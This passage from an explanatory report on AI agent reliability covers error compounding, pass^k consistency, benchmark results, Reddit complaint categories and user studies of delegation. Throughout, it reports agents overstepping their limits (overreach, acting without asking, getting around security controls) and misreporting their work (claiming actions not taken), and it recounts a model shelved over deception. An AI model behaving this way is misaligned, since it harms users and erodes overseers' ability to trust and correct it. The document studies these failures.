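Agents do finish some tasks that take hundreds of tool calls, so the calculation must leave something out. One thing it leaves out is that mistakes often coincide. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong meeting also notifies the wrong people, so the two mistakes spoil one request instead of two. If an agent makes five choices per request and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it gets between 75% of requests entirely right, if no two mistakes ever happen together, and 95%, if all five always do. Assuming independence gives a result near the bottom of that range. Mistakes that coincide spoil fewer requests, but they make each failed request worse.

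The calculation also leaves out correction. If the agent makes a mistake on a share e of its choices, and catches and repairs a share d of those mistakes in time, the chance that all n choices end up right is

(1 − e × (1 − d))ⁿ.

With e at 5% and d at 80%, all five choices come out right 95% of the time, the same as if the agent had been 99% accurate on each choice from the start. Some steps can't be undone, though. If one of the five is sending an email, the figure falls to 0.99⁴ × 0.95, or 91%.

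An agent can correct a mistake only if there is some sign that it made one. A coding agent can rerun the tests and find that its fix didn't work. But if a user asks an agent to cancel a meeting with Sam and it picks the wrong Sam, the deletion goes through without an error. Tool feedback is therefore better at exposing failed steps than misread requests, which the user usually has to correct.

### What completion scores hide

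Most benchmarks report how often an agent completes its task, but a run can count as complete even if the agent broke a rule. Zhang and colleagues found overreach about as often in completed runs as in failed ones. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, therefore checks separately whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and respected the protections in place. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, passing all three checks in 64.0% of runs. Every model broke a process or protection requirement in some runs, from 4% for Claude Opus 5 to 83% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

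A completion score also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. The usual measure of that is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs of a task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes it from a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Researchers average the result over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k is much more lenient, since it requires only one success in k runs.

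*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which is the chance that eight runs chosen at random from those ten are all successes. *AgentWorld* interprets this figure as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula gives the right answer on average over many tasks, but it is very imprecise for a single task with few runs.

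The next table compares recent results with those expected from the single-run rate if all tasks were equally hard and all runs were independent. The everyday tasks come from *ShellBench* (2026), the business tasks from *BizAgentBench* and the audits from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026).

| Tasks and model | Success in one run | Success in all k runs | If runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% (k = 3) | 24% |
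| Business tasks, GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (k = 3) | 23% |
| Financial audits, Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (k = 8) | 5% |
| Financial audits, GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (k = 8) | 0.1% |

As in the repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues, failures cluster on particular tasks, so the agents are more consistent than they would be if runs were independent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three runs on about half of the everyday tasks, in none on a quarter, and in one or two on the remaining 26%. A user who tries the agent once on a task in the last group may get the wrong impression of it. Some of this variation may come from the scoring, as *ShellBench* cautions. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks from existing benchmarks five times and found that, of 24 tasks an agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs, because tasks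 that went from pass to fail cancelled out tasks that went from fail to pass.

Consistency can also change which model looks better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in slightly more runs than GPT-6 Astra (26.6% against 23.4%) and solved more tasks at least once in five attempts (47 against 36). But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks all five times, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5. When an agent is asked to cancel a meeting and email the guests, the first attempt has to be right, so GPT-6 Astra's consistency would matter more.

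The newest models are very consistent on simple questions. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) correctly in all four attempts, compared with 97.8% in a single attempt. At low effort, it got 90.7% right in all four. These scores only measure question answering, so they don't show how reliable an agent is on long tasks in which it makes changes.

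Even a high pass^k would leave part of the definition untested, because the runs repeat the same words in the same starting conditions, while a user's requests and calendar change from day to day. Pass^k also reflects overreach only if the benchmark counts it as a failure.

### What users complain about

Benchmarks measure the failures their designers thought of. To find others, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, excluding plain lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They built a first list of categories from 120 posts, then added six after using a language model to search for missing ones. The final list, called MANDATE, has 23 categories. A language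 model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Its labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified.

| Failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected plan | 11.5% |
| Reporting actions it didn't take | 10.3% |
| Working outside the task ("unsanctioned scope expansion") | 7.5% |
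| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking needlessly | 1.2% |

These shares of complaints don't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the same users delegated without trouble. Complaints about acting without asking outnumber complaints about needless questions by more than three to one, but this doesn't establish that agents ask too little, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relationship to how many of them had experienced it.

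Complaints about agents that didn't follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of the total to 21% over the 18 months. Models probably got better at this, but because these figures are shares of all complaints, the fall could also reflect growth in other kinds. Complaints about wasted time and resources rose over the same period. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users responded to better models by giving them larger tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste effort.

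### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model doesn't always stay within its limits better than the one before, but GPT-6 Astra did in a test OpenAI describes on the model's launch page. The test checks whether a model exceeds its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

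OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken. These may not include the test from the launch page, so the model could still have done well on that test.

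Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes overreach and false reporting as a potentially dangerous combination. A user who receives a false report may learn of the overreach too late to undo it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version, seven weeks after shelving Astra 6.1.

### Failures that users might not notice

In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, the kinds of agent failure that participants rated more serious also tended to be the ones they rated harder to notice. Each participant read scenarios for five of 23 kinds of failure, then rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across all 23 kinds, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The failures rated both most serious and hardest to notice included getting around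 security controls, taking consequential steps without asking and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

Each kind of failure received only 14 to 17 ratings, and many participants were imagining failures they had never experienced. They may also have rated a failure as more severe because it seemed hard to notice, so the ratings for severity and ease of noticing may not be independent. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did participants who only thought it plausible. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so their ratings probably make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

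Participants most often said they would change the agent's instructions in future (36%). Others said they would limit its permissions or check more of its work. One participant had started stating the limits of each task explicitly and reading the changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### Regret after a successful task

Users can also object to an agent's action when they have noticed it and like the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this delegation regret. In the study, 20 computer science students who had never used OpenClaw completed five tasks with it and rated each task from 1 to 5.

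| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review because they might have wanted to add or leave out something. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file, and one complained that it had not mentioned this.

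Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the stakes alone don't explain when people want an agent to ask them. The submission check had the highest stakes, but students could verify the agent's answer before acting on it, whereas they couldn't take back the email once it reached another person. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways. The email had the lowest success rating as well.

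The task description told students to have the email sent, so OpenClaw arguably had express authority and didn't overreach. The students' complaint was that they couldn't first read a message that would go out in their name. The questionnaire may have encouraged this complaint by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task. The students also faced only a few such decisions in a 45-minute session, while many Claude Code users, who saw approval prompts all day, had turned some or all of them off. Still, the user could read a preview of the notice to Sam's guests in a few seconds and remove an offer to meet on Thursday.

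### Delegating compared with doing it by hand

Users have to weigh these failures against the work an assistant saves them. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) examined this trade-off with 73 people who worked through 16 scenarios in a program for managing website content. One group used only the ordinary interface, one relied mainly on an AI assistant, and one could use either. The study concludes that the main benefit of such assistants may be less effort rather than more speed. Participants were no less likely to delegate riskier kinds of operation, and how much they delegated depended more on the person than on the task. People's wish to approve irreversible steps, which was strong among Pochampally's students, may therefore not affect what they choose to delegate.

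*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) compared an agent working alone with people who had AI help in two complex visual programs. The agent was the fastest but got only 79.2% of the tasks right. People with a chat assistant got 91.7% right and took about four minutes per task. People whose assistant guided them inside the program got every task right, in about three minutes each. Most of the difference in accuracy came from one of the two programs. The comparison doesn't show how the agent would perform against people using the programs without AI, because it didn't include any.

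An agent's running time is also only part of the time a task takes. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who supervised an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. Suppose cancelling a meeting by hand takes a minute, while typing the request and reading the agent's report takes half a minute, and repairing a wrong cancellation takes five minutes. Delegation then saves time on average only if the agent fails in fewer than 10% of requests. If each request involves five independent choices and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it fails in 23% of requests, and cancelling by hand is faster on average. At 99% accuracy per choice, it fails in about 5%, and delegating saves an average of 15 seconds.

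She could reduce the failures by stating the limits in her request, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment. But for a task as small as cancelling a meeting, writing a few extra sentences would use up the time she saves by delegating it.

An agent can be much less reliable and still save time on larger tasks. Suppose fixing a set of failing tests would take a programmer two hours by hand. She spends 17 minutes writing the request and reviewing the result, and if the agent fails, she needs 30 minutes to undo its changes before doing the job herself. Delegation saves her time on average as long as the agent fails less than 69% of the time. Someone who couldn't fix the tests would otherwise have to find a person who can or leave them broken. Such gains may help explain why users delegate more despite the failures. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which the share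 of Claude Code interactions that delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

The 69% figure holds only if the programmer's review catches every failure. If it misses one in five, and each missed failure takes ten hours to sort out later, she would do better to fix the tests herself when the agent fails more than 43% of the time.
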